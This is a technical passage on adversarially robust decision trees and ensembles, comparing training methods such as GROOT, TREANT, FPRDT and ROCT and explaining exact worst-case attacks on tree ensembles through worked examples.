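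They also have to cap the leaf values. If all the points on one side have the same class, the exponential loss keeps falling as the leaf value grows, so the best value is infinite. A cap close to 1 worked best in their tests.

For two classes and a single stump, the two placements above allow a simpler method. The learner assumes the right leaf favours class 1 more than the left, places the ambiguous points accordingly and calculates the ordinary best prediction for each leaf. If the predictions agree with the assumption, they are optimal. Otherwise, the learner tries the opposite assumption, and if that fails too, the same prediction in both leaves is optimal. In the three-point example, the first assumption sends the class-1 point left and gives predictions of 0.5 and 0, which contradict it. The opposite assumption fails in the same way, so both leaves predict the average of all three points,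 1/3. This method does not extend to regression, where the attacker may want to send points with different target values to different sides.

### Half points and the minimax theorem

The gap between 0.5 and 2/3 arises because the attacker has to place the class-1 point as a whole before the learner responds. Suppose the attacker could put a fraction q of the point on the left and the rest on the right. The left leaf would then hold one class-0 point and q of a class-1 point, and the attack-first loss would be

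q / (1 + q) + (1 − q) / (2 − q)

This is 0.5 at q = 0 and q = 1 and peaks at q = 1/2, where each leaf contributes a loss of 1/3. The total is then 2/3, the same as the smallest robust loss. The fraction can also be read as the probability that the attacker, choosing at random, picks a given side. The learner doesn't see which side was chosen and can respond only to the probabilities.

The gap closes in the general case too, because of the minimax theorem, which goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. In the version needed here, the order of the minimum and the maximum makes no difference if three conditions hold:

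- The learner's loss is convex in its own choice, here a and b.
- The loss is linear in the attacker's choice, here the fractions.
- The attacker's options form a closed and bounded convex set. Here each fraction lies between 0 and 1.

Requiring each point to go entirely left or right violates the last condition, because half of "left" plus half of "right" is not an allowed option. Once the predictions are fixed, splitting a point between leaves does not help the attacker, since the loss is highest when the whole point goes to the worse leaf. Allowing fractions therefore leaves V_robust unchanged and raises the attack-first loss to V_robust.

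This also explains why the predictions-first order avoids the NP-hardness of XGBoost's worst-case score. In the subset-sum example with slopes of 3, 5 and 8 and a target of 12, an attacker limited to whole points can reduce the score only to about 0.417. With fractions, the attacker can take 3, 5 and half of 8, which reduces the score to 0. The problem was hard because the attacker had to find the right combination of whole points, which is unnecessary when the predictions come first.

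GROOT is connected to this result because Vos and Verwer treat k₀ and k₁, the numbers of ambiguous points on the left, as continuous before rounding them. Under squared loss, all points of a class have the same loss in a given leaf, so fractional values of k₀ and k₁ are equivalent to placing fractions of points on the left. If GROOT kept k₀ and k₁ within their allowed ranges and skipped the rounding, its impurity would correspond exactly to the split's smallest robust loss. Rounding returns it to the attack-first order.

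### When the order changes the chosen tree

In the ten-point example, both orders give the same result at η = 0.50. The worst-case impurity of 0.48 corresponds to an attack-first loss of 10 × 0.48 / 2 = 2.4. If the predictions come first and a is at most b, the attacker sends D and E right and F and G left, so the loss is

3a² + 2(1 − a)² + 3(1 − b)² + 2b²

This loss is lowest at a = 0.4 and b = 0.6, where it is also 2.4. (If a is larger than b, the loss is always above 2.5.) The natural stump predicts 0 and 1, which gives a loss of 4 under attack. On unaltered data, the more cautious predictions have a loss of 1.6, compared with 0 for the natural ones. The cautious predictions do not change the predicted classes, so the adversarial accuracy remains 0.6.

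One can test for a gap without solving the predictions-first problem by calculating the best leaf predictions for the attacker's worst whole placement, then checking whether any ambiguous point would have a higher loss on the other side. If none would, neither player can improve by changing their choice, and the two orders give the same value. At η = 0.50, D has a loss of 0.36 on the right and 0.16 on the left, so the attacker leaves it on the right. The same holds for E and, with the sides reversed, for F and G. In the three-point example, the class-1 point has a loss of 0.25 on the left and 1 on the right, so the attacker would move it to the right.

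TREANT's seven-point example is a regression problem with target values of −2, −1, 0 and four 2s, where only the point with value 0 can cross the threshold. The ordinary leaf values of −1 and 2 have a loss of 5 under attack. TREANT reduces this to 3.7 with leaf values of −1.5 and 1.6. The attack-first order gives the same leaf values, because the point with value 0 still has a higher loss on the right (2.56) than on the left (2.25) at those values. The example is a good argument for adjusting leaf predictions to the attack, but it does not show that the order matters.

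With two classes and squared loss, the attack-first loss can be too low only if the split does not reduce the worst-case loss. If the best leaf predictions differ, each ambiguous point has a strictly higher loss on one side, so the attacker gains nothing by dividing a point between the leaves, and the two orders agree. A gap therefore requires equal predictions in both leaves, as in the three-point example, where the smallest robust loss of 2/3 is also the loss of a single leaf. The classes must also be unequal in number, because with equal numbers an attacker who can equalise the fractions of the two classes on the left can always do so with whole points. The two orders therefore agree at every threshold of the ten-point example, and both give a lower loss at 0.59 than at 0.50.

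An attack-first learner might make a useless split. It would calculate an improvement from 2/3 to 0.5 for splitting the three points, whereas TREANT would keep them in a single leaf because it stops when no split lowers the robust loss. The attack-first learner might also choose a useless split over a slightly useful one. In the earlier 13-point example, with four points of class 0 and nine of class 1, the impurity is 0.426 without a split and 0.413 with the split by the attack-first calculation, but the attacker can make that split useless. Suppose that splitting on another feature, which the attacker cannot change, puts two class-0 and four class-1 points on the left and the rest on the right. This split has an impurity of 0.425, a tiny but real improvement, yet the attack-first learner rejects it because 0.413 is lower.

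These cases support using the robust score for its purpose, which is to rank splits. A learner can recalculate the leaf predictions afterwards. The error also becomes negligible at large nodes. Rounding k₀ and k₁ moves at most half a point of each class, which changes the total squared loss by at most 1 and the impurity by at most 2/n, or 0.002 at a node with 1,000 points. Accepting this error lets GROOT score each threshold with a formula instead of a solver.

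The defence is weaker for regression and for more than two classes, where the gap can affect useful splits. Suppose a point with target value −1 is certain to go left, a point with value 1 is certain to go right, and a point with value 0 is ambiguous. The attack-first loss is 0.5, and the smallest robust loss is 2/3, with leaf values of −2/3 and 2/3. A single leaf would have a loss of 2, so the split is worth making. Now suppose another split, on a feature the attacker cannot change, separates the values −1 and 0 from 1. Its loss is 0.5 whether the leaf values are fixed before or after the attack, so it is the better choice, but the attack-first score is the same for both splits. With three classes, one point of each and the same arrangement as in the first split, the worst-case Gini impurity is 0.333 if the ambiguous point must go entirely to one leaf and 0.444 if it can be divided between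 the two, compared with 0.667 for the unsplit node.

XGBoost's score behaves like regression even when the task has two classes, because its local approximation gives each point its own optimal leaf value, −g/h. These values vary more in later trees, so whether leaf predictions are fixed before or after the attack is more likely to matter there, especially at small nodes where a single point accounts for much of the loss.

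## From one split to a whole tree

A stump has two leaves, and an ambiguous point can land in either. In a deeper tree, an attacker may push a point across several thresholds, but only the leaf where it ends up affects the prediction. A leaf is reachable for a point x if some input in U(x) lands in it. The tree withstands every attack on x if all the reachable leaves predict the right class.

### Checking every leaf

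The comparisons on the path to a leaf combine into one interval for each feature. Let aⱼ be the highest threshold on feature j at which the path turns right, and bⱼ the lowest at which it turns left. The leaf then contains every input with

aⱼ ≤ xⱼ < bⱼ for every feature j

where aⱼ is −∞ and bⱼ is ∞ if the path sets no such limit. Each leaf is therefore a box. If the attacker's uncertainty set is also a box, the leaf is reachable when the two boxes overlap.

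Vos and Verwer use this to measure adversarial accuracy in their GROOT preprint. For each test point, they go through all the leaves and count an error if any reachable leaf predicts the wrong class. The result is exact and quick to compute for a single tree, since a tree of depth 4 has at most 16 leaves.

Consider a tree for the ten-point example that splits feature 1 at 0.59 and then splits the inputs below 0.59 on feature 2 at 0.50. It predicts class 0 if both features are below their thresholds and class 1 otherwise. With ε = 0.1, the check gives:

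| Points | Class | Reachable leaves | Predictions | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, D, E | 0 | Feature 1 below 0.59, feature 2 below 0.50 | 0 | Yes |
| C | 0 | Feature 1 below 0.59, feature 2 at least 0.50 | 1 | No |
| F, G | 1 | Feature 1 below 0.59, feature 2 at least 0.50; feature 1 at least 0.59 | 1 and 1 | Yes |
| H, I, J | 1 | Feature 1 at least 0.59 | 1 | Yes |

The adversarial accuracy is 0.9. The attacker can push F and G across the root's threshold, but this doesn't change their predicted class, because both leaves they can reach predict class 1.

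### Testing one threshold at a time

During training, it is more convenient to follow each point down the tree and test at every node whether the attacker can send it left, right or both ways. A leaf counts as reachable if the attacker can send the point along every branch on the path to it. Each test involves only one threshold, so a leaf might count as reachable even though no single perturbed input satisfies all the comparisons. This cannot happen when the uncertainty set is a box and the leaf's own box is not empty.

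To prove this, it is enough to find a suitable value for each feature separately, because the attacker can choose the features independently. If a point passes all the tests on feature j, then xⱼ − lⱼ < bⱼ and xⱼ + hⱼ ≥ aⱼ. Take

x′ⱼ = max(xⱼ − lⱼ, aⱼ)

This value is at least aⱼ, and it is below bⱼ because both xⱼ − lⱼ and aⱼ are. It also lies between xⱼ − lⱼ and xⱼ + hⱼ, so the attacker can produce it. Choosing every feature this way gives an input in U(x) that lands in the leaf. Conversely, any input that lands in the leaf satisfies every comparison on the path, so every reachable leaf passes the tests.

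This applies the earlier rule, that boxes which overlap in pairs all share a point, to one feature at a time. The three intervals are the attacker's range, the values below bⱼ and the values from aⱼ upwards. The last two overlap only if aⱼ < bⱼ, which is why the leaf must not be empty. Suppose a tree splits feature 1 at 0.50 and then splits the right-hand branch at 0.45 on the same feature. The attacker can move point D, at 0.45, above 0.50 or below 0.45, so D can pass each of the two tests leading to the leaf for values of at least 0.50 and below 0.45. But no number passes both, so that leaf is empty and D cannot reach it.

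Under an ℓ1 budget, the features are no longer independent, so a leaf can pass every test and still be unreachable, as in the earlier example of the point at (0.42, 0.42). An exact check of a finished tree is still easy. The distance from the point to the leaf's interval on feature j is

dⱼ = max(aⱼ − xⱼ, xⱼ − bⱼ, 0)

and the leaf is reachable if these distances add up to at most ε, apart from ties at bⱼ. Tests at single nodes can only add unreachable leaves to the list, so they underestimate the tree's robustness and never overestimate it.

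TREANT's rules also share a budget, so Calzavara and colleagues store with each training point how much of it the attacker has used to bring the point to the current node. The attacker can use only what remains. They also let each path split at most once on any feature the attacker can change. Otherwise, they would have to track how far each change moved the feature as well as how much of the budget it used.

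### Passing ambiguous points down the tree

Once a greedy learner has chosen a split, it has to divide the training points between the two new nodes. An ambiguous point can reach both, but GROOT passes it to only one. GROOT uses the worst-case numbers k₀ and k₁ from the split's score to work out how many points have to change sides, then picks that many at random from the ambiguous ones. Points of the same class are interchangeable in that split's score, but they may differ on other features, so the random choice can affect later splits.

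The learner then chooses each new node's split using only the points assigned to that node, and ignores others that the attacker could still send there. Suppose a learner has only feature 1 of the ten-point example and splits it at 0.50. (A good robust score would rank other thresholds higher, but the same problem can arise at any node with ambiguous points.) In the worst case, all four ambiguous points cross the threshold. The left node then receives A, B, C, F and G, which a split at 0.41 separates perfectly. The right node receives D, E, H, I and J, which a split at 0.59 separates perfectly.

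The tree misclassifies D, E, F and G even without an attack, although the learner counts all ten points as correct under attack. D and E lie between 0.41 and 0.50, where the tree predicts class 1 because training sent F and G there. F and G lie between 0.50 and 0.59, where it predicts class 0. The natural stump classifies all the unaltered points correctly.

Guo, Teng and colleagues (2022) prove in *Fast Provably Robust Decision Trees and Boosting* that this optimism applies to the training objective in general. Minimising the worst-case Gini impurity minimises a lower bound on the tree's robust squared loss, so a low impurity does not guarantee a low loss.

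### Attack invariance

TREANT also passes each point only to the side where its loss is larger, but it adds constraints to keep the loss larger on that side as the tree grows. These constraints enforce what Calzavara and colleagues call attack invariance. When TREANT replaces a leaf with a new split, at least one of the two new leaves must remain among the attacker's best options for every point that training had placed in the old leaf.

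Their seven-point regression example shows why this is necessary. After the first split, the robust loss is 3.7. The ambiguous point, whose target is 0, has a loss of 2.25 on the left and 2.56 on the right, so TREANT passes it to the right. There, a second split on a feature the attacker cannot change groups the point with one of the four points whose target is 2. Without constraints, their shared leaf gets the value 1, and the leaf with the other three points gets the value 2.

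This lowers the ambiguous point's loss on the right from 2.56 to 1, so the attacker now leaves the point on the left, where its loss is still 2.25. The total robust loss rises to 3.75, which makes the larger tree worse than the smaller one.

TREANT prevents this by requiring every later subtree on the right to give the ambiguous point a loss of at least 2.25, and every one on the left a loss of at most 2.25. The shared leaf then needs a value of at least 1.5, and at 1.5 the total robust loss falls to 3. TREANT passes these constraints down to each new node that the point can reach, and the solver applies them when it chooses the leaf values.

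Applied to the earlier tree with its root at 0.50, the same constraints prevent the reversed predictions. The stump's best leaf values were 0.4 and 0.6, so D has a loss of 0.16 on the left and 0.36 on the right. Every leaf that D can reach on the left must keep its loss at or below 0.16, which means a value of at most 0.4. The leaf between 0.41 and 0.50 therefore cannot take the value 1. (TREANT itself would not build this tree, because it uses feature 1 twice on a path.)

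The constraints rule out some trees that would be better overall, because they hold the attacker to choices that were best when the tree was smaller. Vos and Verwer nevertheless suggest that attack invariance may explain why TREANT did better than GROOT on some data sets.

### Counting errors across all the leaves

For every training point, Guo and colleagues' Fast Provably Robust Decision Tree (FPRDT) stores the number of reachable leaves that predict the wrong class, instead of assigning ambiguous points to one side of a split. It counts a point as an error if that number is at least 1.

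Suppose FPRDT is about to split one leaf. Let Kᵢ be 1 if point i can already reach a wrong prediction in some other leaf, and 0 otherwise. The number of errors after the split is

Σᵢ max{Kᵢ, wrongᵢ(left), wrongᵢ(right)}

where each "wrong" is 1 if the point can reach that new leaf and the leaf predicts the wrong class. FPRDT tries every feature, up to three thresholds per point, and all four ways of giving the two new leaves a class. It makes the best split only if the number of errors falls.

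A point with Kᵢ = 1 counts as an error whatever the new split is, so FPRDT can ignore it when choosing that split. Starting from the root at 0.50, FPRDT splits the left side at 0.41 and predicts class 1 between 0.41 and 0.50. F and G can then no longer reach a wrong prediction, while D and E still can, as they could before the split. FPRDT does not split the right side, because predicting class 0 between 0.50 and 0.59 would let F and G reach a wrong prediction without protecting D and E.

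The three approaches therefore produce different trees from the same root:

| Approach | Below 0.41 | 0.41 to 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.59 | 0.59 and above | Accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each point passed to its worst side | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The same, with attack invariance | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| FPRDT | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Guo and colleagues use the 0–1 loss partly for speed. After sorting a feature's candidate thresholds, FPRDT can score each one in constant time from running counts, so the work for one feature grows as n log n, as in GROOT. With squared or logarithmic loss, each threshold would need work proportional to n. They describe the method as a compromise between local optimisation, which considers only the current node, and global optimisation, which chooses all the nodes together. FPRDT takes every leaf into account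 but never revises an earlier split.

### When the better split leads to a worse tree

A greedy learner can make a poor first split even when it counts the errors exactly. In the ten-point example, GROOT first splits on feature 1 at the threshold 0.59, because this split has a worst-case impurity of 0.286, compared with 0.32 for the split on feature 2. The best second split then gives the three-leaf tree from the beginning of this section, which has an adversarial accuracy of 0.9.

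No other second split would do better. After the root splits at 0.59, points A to G can reach the left node. On feature 1, the attacker can make D and E overlap with F and G. On feature 2, C has the same value as F and G. A single split therefore cannot separate the classes.

Starting with the lower-scoring split on feature 2 works better:

| Feature 2 | Next split on feature 1 | Left leaf, class 0 | Right leaf, class 1 |
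|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | 0.59 | A, B, D, E | H |
| At least 0.50 | 0.41 | C | F, G, I, J |

E can rise only to 0.58 and H can fall only to 0.60, so neither crosses 0.59. Likewise, C can rise only to 0.40 and F can fall only to 0.42. The adversarial accuracy is 1.

Chen and colleagues' learner would find this tree by luck. It tests only midpoints, so it begins with feature 2, and 0.59 and 0.41 happen to be midpoints in the two new nodes. In this example, a more thorough search for the best first split leads to a worse depth-two tree. With a third level, the tree that starts at 0.59 can also reach an adversarial accuracy of 1 by separating C from F and G at 0.41.

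FPRDT scores the two starting points equally because each stump makes two errors under attack. The published pseudocode keeps the first of several equally good splits, so the result depends on the order of the features. This is a disadvantage of using 0–1 loss as a splitting criterion, since it does not measure how well a split prepares the node for further splits.

A greedy learner can also fail completely. In XOR ("exclusive or") data, the class depends on whether two features lie on the same side of their midpoints. Suppose there are two class-0 points at (0.25, 0.25) and (0.75, 0.75), and two class-1 points at (0.25, 0.75) and (0.75, 0.25). Splitting either feature at 0.50 leaves one point of each class on each side, so the impurity stays at 0.5. TREANT and FPRDT would not split at all, because they require an improvement. Yet a tree of depth two classifies all four points correctly,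 even with ε = 0.1.

Vos and Verwer ran GROOT and TREANT on a larger XOR data set with ε = 0.1, and neither found a good tree. Ordinary greedy training has the same weakness, so the attacker is not the cause. Robust training also has a second weakness, because a split that looks good when it is chosen may expose points that a different split would have kept safe.

### Optimising the whole tree at once

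Vos and Verwer developed ROCT (Robust Optimal Classification Trees) to avoid greedy choices. It jointly chooses all the splits and leaf classes of a tree of a given depth, and solves the robust objective exactly for 0–1 loss if the solver runs for long enough.

The objective asks for the worst of infinitely many inputs in each U(xᵢ). All inputs in the same leaf get the same prediction, however, so the attacker only has to choose among the reachable leaves. If leaf t predicts class cₜ, the loss there is |cₜ − yᵢ|, which is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a right one. The largest of these losses is 1 exactly when at least one reachable leaf is wrong. Training therefore becomes

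minimise over trees: the number of points i with a reachable leaf t where cₜ ≠ yᵢ

This is a single minimisation, with no separate search for attacks. The solver has a variable eᵢ for each point, and constraints force eᵢ to be 1 if any reachable leaf is wrong. Because the solver minimises the sum of the eᵢ, it sets every other eᵢ to 0. A similar conversion would work for other losses, by requiring eᵢ to be at least as large as the loss in every reachable leaf, but 0–1 loss has the advantage of needing only yes-or-no variables.

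Vos and Verwer conclude that, for decision trees, the min-max form does not make robust training much harder than ordinary training. They are right about the min-max form, but finding an optimal tree remains hard because, even with ε = 0, ROCT solves the ordinary optimal-tree problem, which is NP-complete.

### Encoding the tree for a solver

Much of ROCT's notation comes from a method that Bertsimas and Dunn published in 2017 for ordinary optimal trees. The main variables are:

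| Variable | Meaning |
|---|---|
| aⱼₘ | Node m splits on feature j |
| bₘ | The threshold of node m |
| sᵢₘ₀ and sᵢₘ₁ | Point i can go left, or right, at node m |
| cₜ | The class that leaf t predicts |
| eᵢ | An attacker can get point i misclassified |

Three rules connect them:

- Each node splits on exactly one feature.
- If a point's lowest possible value on that feature is at most bₘ, then sᵢₘ₀ = 1. If its highest possible value is above bₘ, then sᵢₘ₁ = 1. (ROCT sends ties to the left.)
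- If point i can take every branch on the path to leaf t, and cₜ is the wrong class, then eᵢ = 1.

For the natural stump with ε = 0.1, point D can take any value from 0.35 to 0.55, so it can reach either leaf. The right leaf predicts class 1, which forces D's error variable to 1. Point C can rise only to 0.40, so nothing forces its "right" variable to 1, and the solver leaves it at 0. These rules test one threshold at a time, so they are exact for boxes but would overestimate errors under an ℓ1 budget. Empty leaves are not a problem, because they can only add errors and the solver can avoid them.

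A mixed-integer linear solver handles linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a leaf at depth d, one can write the last rule as

eᵢ ≥ (sum of the d variables on the path) + wᵢₜ − d

where wᵢₜ is 1 if the leaf's class is wrong for point i. This is cₜ for a class-0 point and 1 − cₜ for a class-1 point, so it is linear too. The right-hand side is 1 if the point can reach the leaf and the class is wrong. Otherwise, it is 0 or negative and has no effect.

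A MaxSAT solver works only with statements that are true or false. It must satisfy all the "hard" statements and satisfies as many "soft" ones as it can. ROCT's rules are the hard statements, and each point has one soft statement, "eᵢ is false". The threshold cannot be a real number, so ROCT represents it with a row of true-or-false variables, one for each candidate value in ascending order. If one variable is true, all the later ones must be true, and the threshold lies where the row switches from false to true.

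With a continuous threshold, the size of the problem grows with 2ᵈ · n. With a row of candidates, it also grows with the number of features. Either way, the time to solve it can grow exponentially, though this worst case does not always occur in practice. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, report that better algorithms and hardware have made mixed-integer solvers between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s. ROCT can also start from a GROOT tree and improve it, which Vos and Verwer call a warm start.

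### A bound for any model

An optimal tree of a given depth may still score badly, either because the tree is too small or because the data don't allow a better result. The earlier bound from conflicting pairs, which applies to every kind of model, helps tell these cases apart.

Finding the largest number of pairs is a standard problem called maximum bipartite matching. Vos and Verwer draw a line between every two conflicting points, and a matching algorithm selects as many lines as possible without using any point twice. If it selects m lines among n points, no model can achieve adversarial accuracy above 1 − m/n on those points.

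With feature 1 alone and ε = 0.1, D and E each conflict with both F and G. The largest matching has two lines, for example D with F and E with G, so the bound is 0.8. The stump at 0.59 reaches this bound, so no model that uses only feature 1 can do better on these points. Adding feature 2 removes all four conflicts, because its value is 0.2 for D and E and 0.8 for F and G. The bound rises to 1, and the best tree of depth two reaches it.

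A sufficiently flexible model can always reach the bound on the points used to compute it. By König's theorem, the number of lines in the largest matching equals the number of points in the smallest set that touches every line. Here, D and E form such a set. If a model is allowed to get those two wrong, no remaining points of different classes conflict, so it can classify all of them correctly. A deep enough tree can do this too, because two boxes that do not overlap always leave room for a threshold between them on some feature. However, the bound does not apply to new points, and a tree that deep may fit chance patterns in the training data.

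The conflicts can also help the solver. At least one point in each conflicting pair must be an error, and Vos and Verwer point out in a short summary of ROCT that adding this as a constraint can reduce the solving time.

### How close greedy trees come to the optimum

Vos and Verwer tested ROCT on eight data sets with between 277 and 6,497 points. They used the matching bound to choose three values of ε for each. As ε grows, the bound falls from near 1 to the share of the more common class, and they chose values 25%, 50% and 75% of the way along this range. Each method had 30 minutes for training and selected its tree depth by cross-validation. The mean results on test data over the 24 cases were:

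| Method | Mean adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary decision tree | 0.388 |
| TREANT | 0.692 |
| ROCT, mixed-integer solver | 0.720 |
| GROOT | 0.726 |
| ROCT, best MaxSAT solver | 0.729 |
| ROCT, mixed-integer solver with warm start | 0.735 |

TREANT's result is partly due to the time limit, because a method that could not return a tree in time had to predict a single class. The warm-started version of ROCT beat GROOT in six cases, tied in 15 and lost in three. Some of its wins rest on few test points. Its largest lead, 0.750 against 0.643 on a data set about printing defects, is a difference of six test points out of about 56. On a diabetes data set, both methods did no better than always predicting the more common class.

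Accuracy on the training data shows more directly how much greedy training loses, because ROCT searches for the optimum on that data. In most cases, GROOT's adversarial accuracy was within 5% of the best tree the MaxSAT solver found in two hours. The lowest ratio of GROOT's accuracy to the solver's was about 0.87, and all the others were at least 0.92. For many data sets, however, the solver could not prove that its trees were optimal beyond depth two, so deeper GROOT trees may be further from the optimum than these ratios suggest.

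Demirören's bachelor's thesis, *The Search for Optimal Robust Classification Trees* (2025), replaces the general-purpose solver with RobTree, a search designed for this problem. At depth two, RobTree found an optimal tree and proved it optimal in all 24 cases, taking less than 12 minutes for the slowest. With a limit of 30 minutes, ROCT's MaxSAT version ran out of time in six cases and its warm-started mixed-integer version in 21. The optimal trees had a mean adversarial accuracy of 0.733 on the training data, compared with 0.709 for GROOT. GROOT reached about 97% of the optimum on average, but its tree was optimal in only two cases.

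RobTree saves time in several ways. Demirören proves that an optimal tree needs only thresholds at the upper ends of the points' ranges, x + h, which are half as many as ROCT considers. In the ten-point example, these include 0.58 and 0.40 on feature 1 and 0.3 on feature 2. With ties going left, they give the same perfect result as 0.59, 0.41 and 0.50. Moving from one such threshold to the next removes at most one error, so if a threshold leads to 20 errors and the search has already found a tree with 15, it can skip the next five.

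Many fast methods for ordinary optimal trees find the best left and right subtrees separately and reuse the results. This does not work for robust trees, because a point that the attacker can move to either side of the split belongs to both subtrees but counts as only one error. If the left subtree already misclassifies the point, the right subtree can misclassify it too without adding an error, so the best right subtree depends on the left one. RobTree therefore searches over both together, but so far only for trees of depth two.

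In 2025, Demirören knew of no exact method other than ROCT for training trees against this kind of attacker, and described two other mixed-integer approaches as protecting against noise and random changes instead. For deeper trees or larger data sets, greedy training remains the practical choice. Some of its errors can be fixed after training. Demirören cites a method that assigns new classes to the leaves of a finished tree. In the tree with its root at 0.50 and reversed predictions in the middle, giving both middle leaves the same class would raise adversarial accuracy from 0.6 to 0.8 without moving a threshold.

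## Finding the worst input for a finished ensemble

Checking a single finished tree only requires going through its leaves to see which ones the attacker can reach. This does not work for a forest or a boosted model, because an input lies in the box of exactly one leaf in each tree and the model adds up the values of those leaves. (A majority vote works the same way if every leaf has the value −1 or +1.) To change the prediction, an attacker needs one leaf from each tree such that the values add up to the wrong sign and the boxes all share a point inside the uncertainty set.

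Two stumps on a single feature show why the second condition matters. The model predicts class +1 if the total is above 0. An input of class +1 has x = 0.5, and ε = 0.1. The first stump votes −1 if x ≥ 0.55 and +2 otherwise. The second votes −1 if x < 0.45 and +2 otherwise. The attacker can reach both leaves of each stump, which gives four combinations:

| First stump | Second stump | Total | Inputs in both boxes |
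|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | −1 | +1 | Below 0.45 |
| +2 | +2 | +4 | From 0.45 up to 0.55 |
| −1 | +2 | +1 | 0.55 and above |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | None |

Only the last combination would change the prediction, but no number is both below 0.45 and at least 0.55. Therefore, no attack on this input can change the model's prediction, although an attack can change the output of each stump on its own. With 20 trees of eight leaves each, there are about 10¹⁸ combinations, too many to list.

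### The smallest change and the yes-or-no question

An attack can search for the smallest perturbation that changes an input's prediction, or check whether any perturbation within a given ε changes it. Knowing the size of the smallest perturbation answers the check for every ε. Repeated checks can also find that size by binary search, with each check halving the range of possible values. Ten checks narrow a range of 1 to about 0.001.

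Measuring adversarial accuracy takes only one yes-or-no answer per test point. Gerlach and colleagues point out that this is potentially much easier than finding the smallest attack, because the solver can stop at the first successful attack instead of proving that no smaller one exists. They adjusted their solver's settings accordingly.

A successful attack gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest change that alters the ensemble's prediction, but a failed attack proves nothing about that size. Verification gives a lower bound by proving that no change up to some size succeeds. An exact method finds the smallest size itself.

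### The mixed-integer program

Kantchelian and colleagues find the smallest change with a mixed-integer linear program. It describes the altered input x′ only by the outcome of each comparison in the model. For the two stumps, it has two threshold variables:

- p₁ is 1 if x′ < 0.45 and 0 otherwise.
- p₂ is 1 if x′ < 0.55 and 0 otherwise.

An input below 0.45 is also below 0.55, so the program requires p₁ ≤ p₂. When a feature has more thresholds, the program sorts them and requires p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p_K.

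Each leaf also has a variable, which is 1 if x′ lands there. Let l₁ and l₂ be the left and right leaves of the first stump, and l₃ and l₄ those of the second. The constraints that tie them to the thresholds are

l₁ = p₂, l₂ = 1 − p₂, l₃ = p₁, l₄ = 1 − p₁

Finally, the attack must change the prediction, so 2l₁ − l₂ − l₃ + 2l₄ ≤ 0. Substituting the threshold variables turns this into

1 + 3(p₂ − p₁) ≤ 0

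which is impossible when p₁ ≤ p₂. The solver reports that the program has no solution, which proves that no input at any distance gets the prediction −1. Without the constraint p₁ ≤ p₂, the solver could choose p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0, the impossible combination with a total of −2.

Deeper trees need a weaker constraint below the root. The earlier tree splits feature 1 at 0.59 and then splits the left side on feature 2 at 0.50. Its leaves, from left to right, have variables l₁, l₂ and l₃. Every input passes the root, so l₁ + l₂ = p_root = 1 − l₃. Some inputs never reach the second node, so the program requires only l₁ ≤ p_node ≤ 1 − l₂. If x′ goes right at the root, l₁ and l₂ are both 0 and p_node can take either value.

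The objective is the size of the change. Moving a feature within a gap between thresholds does not affect the prediction, so the attacker never needs to go beyond the nearest edge of the chosen gap. A feature with K thresholds therefore has at most K + 1 relevant distances, and a weighted sum of its threshold variables can represent them. For x = 0.5 in the example, the distance is

0.05 · p₁ + 0.05 · (1 − p₂)

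apart from a margin of 0.0001 that Kantchelian and colleagues use to handle ties. For ℓ1 the program adds up these distances over the features, for ℓ2 their squares, and for ℓ0 a 1 for each changed feature. For ℓ∞ it minimises one extra variable that must be at least as large as every feature's distance.

The program can also exclude impossible inputs using rules that a plain box cannot express. For example, if a category is encoded as K yes-or-no columns, exactly one of which must be 1, the variables for "this column is below 0.5" must add up to K − 1.

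### Why the problem is NP-hard

The program's size grows in proportion to the model's, but solving it can take exponential time. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that finding an input with a positive total is NP-complete, even with no limit on distance. They translate 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a tree ensemble. A 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of m clauses such as "A or not B or C".

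Each variable becomes a feature, with values above 0.5 meaning "true". Each clause becomes a tree that checks its three variables. The clause above fails only if A is false, B is true and C is false, so the leaf for that case gets −m and every other leaf gets +1. The total is m if all the clauses hold, and at most −m + (m − 1) = −1 if any clause fails. An attacker who could always find a positive total quickly could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

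These trees have three levels, but the problem is still hard with two. Deciding whether some assignment of truth values satisfies at least k of a list of two-variable clauses is also NP-complete. A two-level tree can output 1 if its clause holds and 0 if it fails, and subtracting k − ½ from the sum of the trees' outputs makes the result positive exactly when at least k clauses hold.

The proof concerns the hardest ensembles one could construct, not those that ordinary training produces. Vidal and Ferry stress that modern solvers can often handle large cases of NP-hard problems.

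### The digit experiment

Kantchelian and colleagues tested their program on models that distinguish the handwritten digits 2 and 6. The boosted model had 1,000 trees of depth 4 and a test error of 0.25%, and the random forest had 80 trees of depth up to 22 and an error of 0.20%. For 100 test images that every model classified correctly, they looked for the smallest change that caused a misclassification under ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The tree ensembles were the most brittle models under all four norms.

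The solver found the exact smallest change for the trees, the linear models and a model built from linear pieces. For the neural network and the support vector machine, Kantchelian and colleagues had to use heuristic searches, which may have missed smaller changes. These two models may therefore be less robust than they appear, but this uncertainty does not affect the result that trees are more fragile than linear models.

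On a boosted model hardened against ℓ0 attacks, the solver did not finish within a day on a six-core machine. Kantchelian and colleagues instead started it from the result of a fast attack, which repeatedly changes the single most damaging feature, and took the best solution found after an hour. The smallest changes needed to fool this model may therefore be smaller than those reported, but not larger. So hardening did weaken the model under the other three norms, but its apparent gain under ℓ0 is less certain.

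### Sums of stumps under a box

The problem becomes easy if every tree is a stump and the uncertainty set is a box. Each stump uses one feature, so the total is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, and the attacker can minimise each without affecting the others. Andriushchenko and Hein use this to find the exact worst total for an input of class +1 as follows:

1. Group the stumps by feature and sort each group's thresholds.
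2. Move along the thresholds, keeping a running total of the votes in each gap.
3. For each feature, take the lowest total in any gap the attacker can reach.
4. Add up these lowest totals.

For class −1 the method uses the highest totals instead. Sorting takes the most time, so the running time for T stumps grows as T log T. In the example, the totals in the three gaps are +1, +4 and +1, so the worst total is +1 and the input is safe. If the model had a third stump on another feature, where the attacker could get a vote of −2, the worst total would be −1 and the attack would succeed.

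### What changes under a shared budget

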